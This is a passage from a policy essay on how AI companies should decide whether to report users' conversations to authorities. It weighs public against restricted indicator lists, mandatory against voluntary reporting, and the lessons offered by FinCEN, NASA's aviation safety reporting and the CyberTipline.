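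*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) offers human reviewers eight criteria drawn from the rules for therapists, email providers and online platforms. A referral to the authorities must involve serious physical harm, rest on facts in the conversation, go through a human reviewer and pass on no more than necessary. Normally the danger should also be imminent and the target identifiable, but a company could make an exception if the user had clearly prepared for an attack without giving a date. Companies should refer suicidal users to crisis services, not the police.

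These are questions for a reviewer, not red flags, and a company couldn't run them as software. They are also far from current practice. In 27 public documents from six American AI companies, no company disclosed which facts decide a referral. The three people who read the documents, who also wrote the paper, started with identical instructions and gave the same verdict on 40 of 48 points. If trained readers disagree about what the policies mean, ordinary users have little chance of predicting when a company will report them.

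Expert reviewers also need facts they don't have. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that in Tumbler Ridge the police knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. CIGI uses this to argue against a duty to report, since companies judge fragments of language without context. But Tumbler Ridge is also the strongest case for corroboration. Neither the chats nor the police file may have been enough alone, and a reviewer who could see both would have had two largely independent reasons for concern.

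### Should offenders be able to read the list?

FinCEN publishes its alerts in full, so gangs can read them, but how much this helps them depends on the flag. If a flag gives a number, criminals can stay under it, as they can with the $10,000 cash rule. A flag that describes something the crime requires helps them much less. A gang that learns banks look for accounts emptied within an hour can leave the money there for a week, but then victims have a week to complain and the bank has money to freeze.

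Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't test or object to a list they can't see. Critics could challenge FinCEN's advice on taxpayer numbers and unauthorised workers because they had read it. Gangs would also have reason to target a small bank or property website that never received the list.

Cheon and colleagues would have companies disclose the facts that decide a referral but not how their detection software works. A similar division suits a shared list. The public part would contain the typology, the observable facts, the innocent explanations and the expected action. Numerical thresholds, file fingerprints and account details would go only to registered companies. Biological threats need tighter limits, because a precise account of what worries experts could itself be useful to an attacker. Kolt and colleagues call this an information hazard, and would let a developer report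 a dangerous ability to only some government agencies.

Someone then has to decide who may register. Kolt and colleagues proposed that AI developers should receive information only if they contribute it. That rule prevents free-riding, but here it would shut out small banks that have nothing to contribute yet. Croxton and colleagues would instead give contributors earlier or fuller access. That seems better for fraud, where companies that didn't get the warning are the most vulnerable. Gekker and colleagues suggest exploring membership rules, levels of access and fees for any AI information-sharing body. It seems wise to do this before the centre opens, because disputes over these matters could otherwise close it before it has produced results.

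### Should reporting be compulsory?

The argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary reporters stop reporting or never start, as Automated Indicator Sharing and Telegram's record with the CyberTipline both show. In the US drug regulator's central database, an estimated 90 percent of reports come from manufacturers, which are required to report. Mandatory reporting can also improve behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research finding that when states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by about 10 percent on average, possibly because the companies took more care.

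The best-known voluntary system is in aviation. Since 1975, pilots and other staff have sent more than two million reports of safety problems to a programme that the aviation regulator pays for but NASA runs. NASA can't punish an airline. It removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports as grounds for a penalty. American railways copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

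Wei and Heim doubt that reporting would work as well in AI as in aviation. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and the trade unions that help run some of the airline programmes hardly exist in AI. Developers might still be more willing to report scammers than their own mistakes, because a report about a scammer reveals less about the model.

The main danger of requiring companies to report misuse, as with chats, is that it discourages them from looking for it. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety test results could similarly discourage developers from testing rigorously, and Wei and Heim add that firms expecting a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records. An article in The Conversation proposes a narrow duty to warn that would apply only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case. That would spare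 the police most of the false alarms, but it would also discourage companies from looking.

Requiring companies to report can also lead them to file reports just to protect themselves. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, says in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". O'Brien and colleagues expect vague definitions to cause under-reporting as well, because some companies would hold back for fear that a report fell outside the legal protections.

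The best approach probably depends on how clear the signs of each threat are. A duty to report works tolerably well for known abuse images because the company can tell what it has to report. The law-school proposal to copy that duty for violent threats is less convincing, since a threatening sentence is often not a crime. For fraud, a voluntary system with a safe harbour would let developers pass on a suspicion without first proving it. Cheon and colleagues describe a middle course, proposed by the legal scholar Lior in 2026, in which AI companies could owe a narrow duty to warn, judged case by case as with therapists.

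Lawmakers could reduce companies' incentive to ignore misuse, without ordering them to search for it, by requiring each company to publish what it looks for, how many accounts its staff review and how many it reports. A company that had stopped looking would then have to disclose that. Regulators could also punish a lack of monitoring more harshly than a missed case, as FinCEN has proposed for banks.

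Whichever system lawmakers choose, companies that file reports will want feedback. Some railways left the safety programme because they thought it was ineffective. An AI developer would have much the same reason to leave if it heard as little about the suspected scammers it reported as banks hear about theirs.
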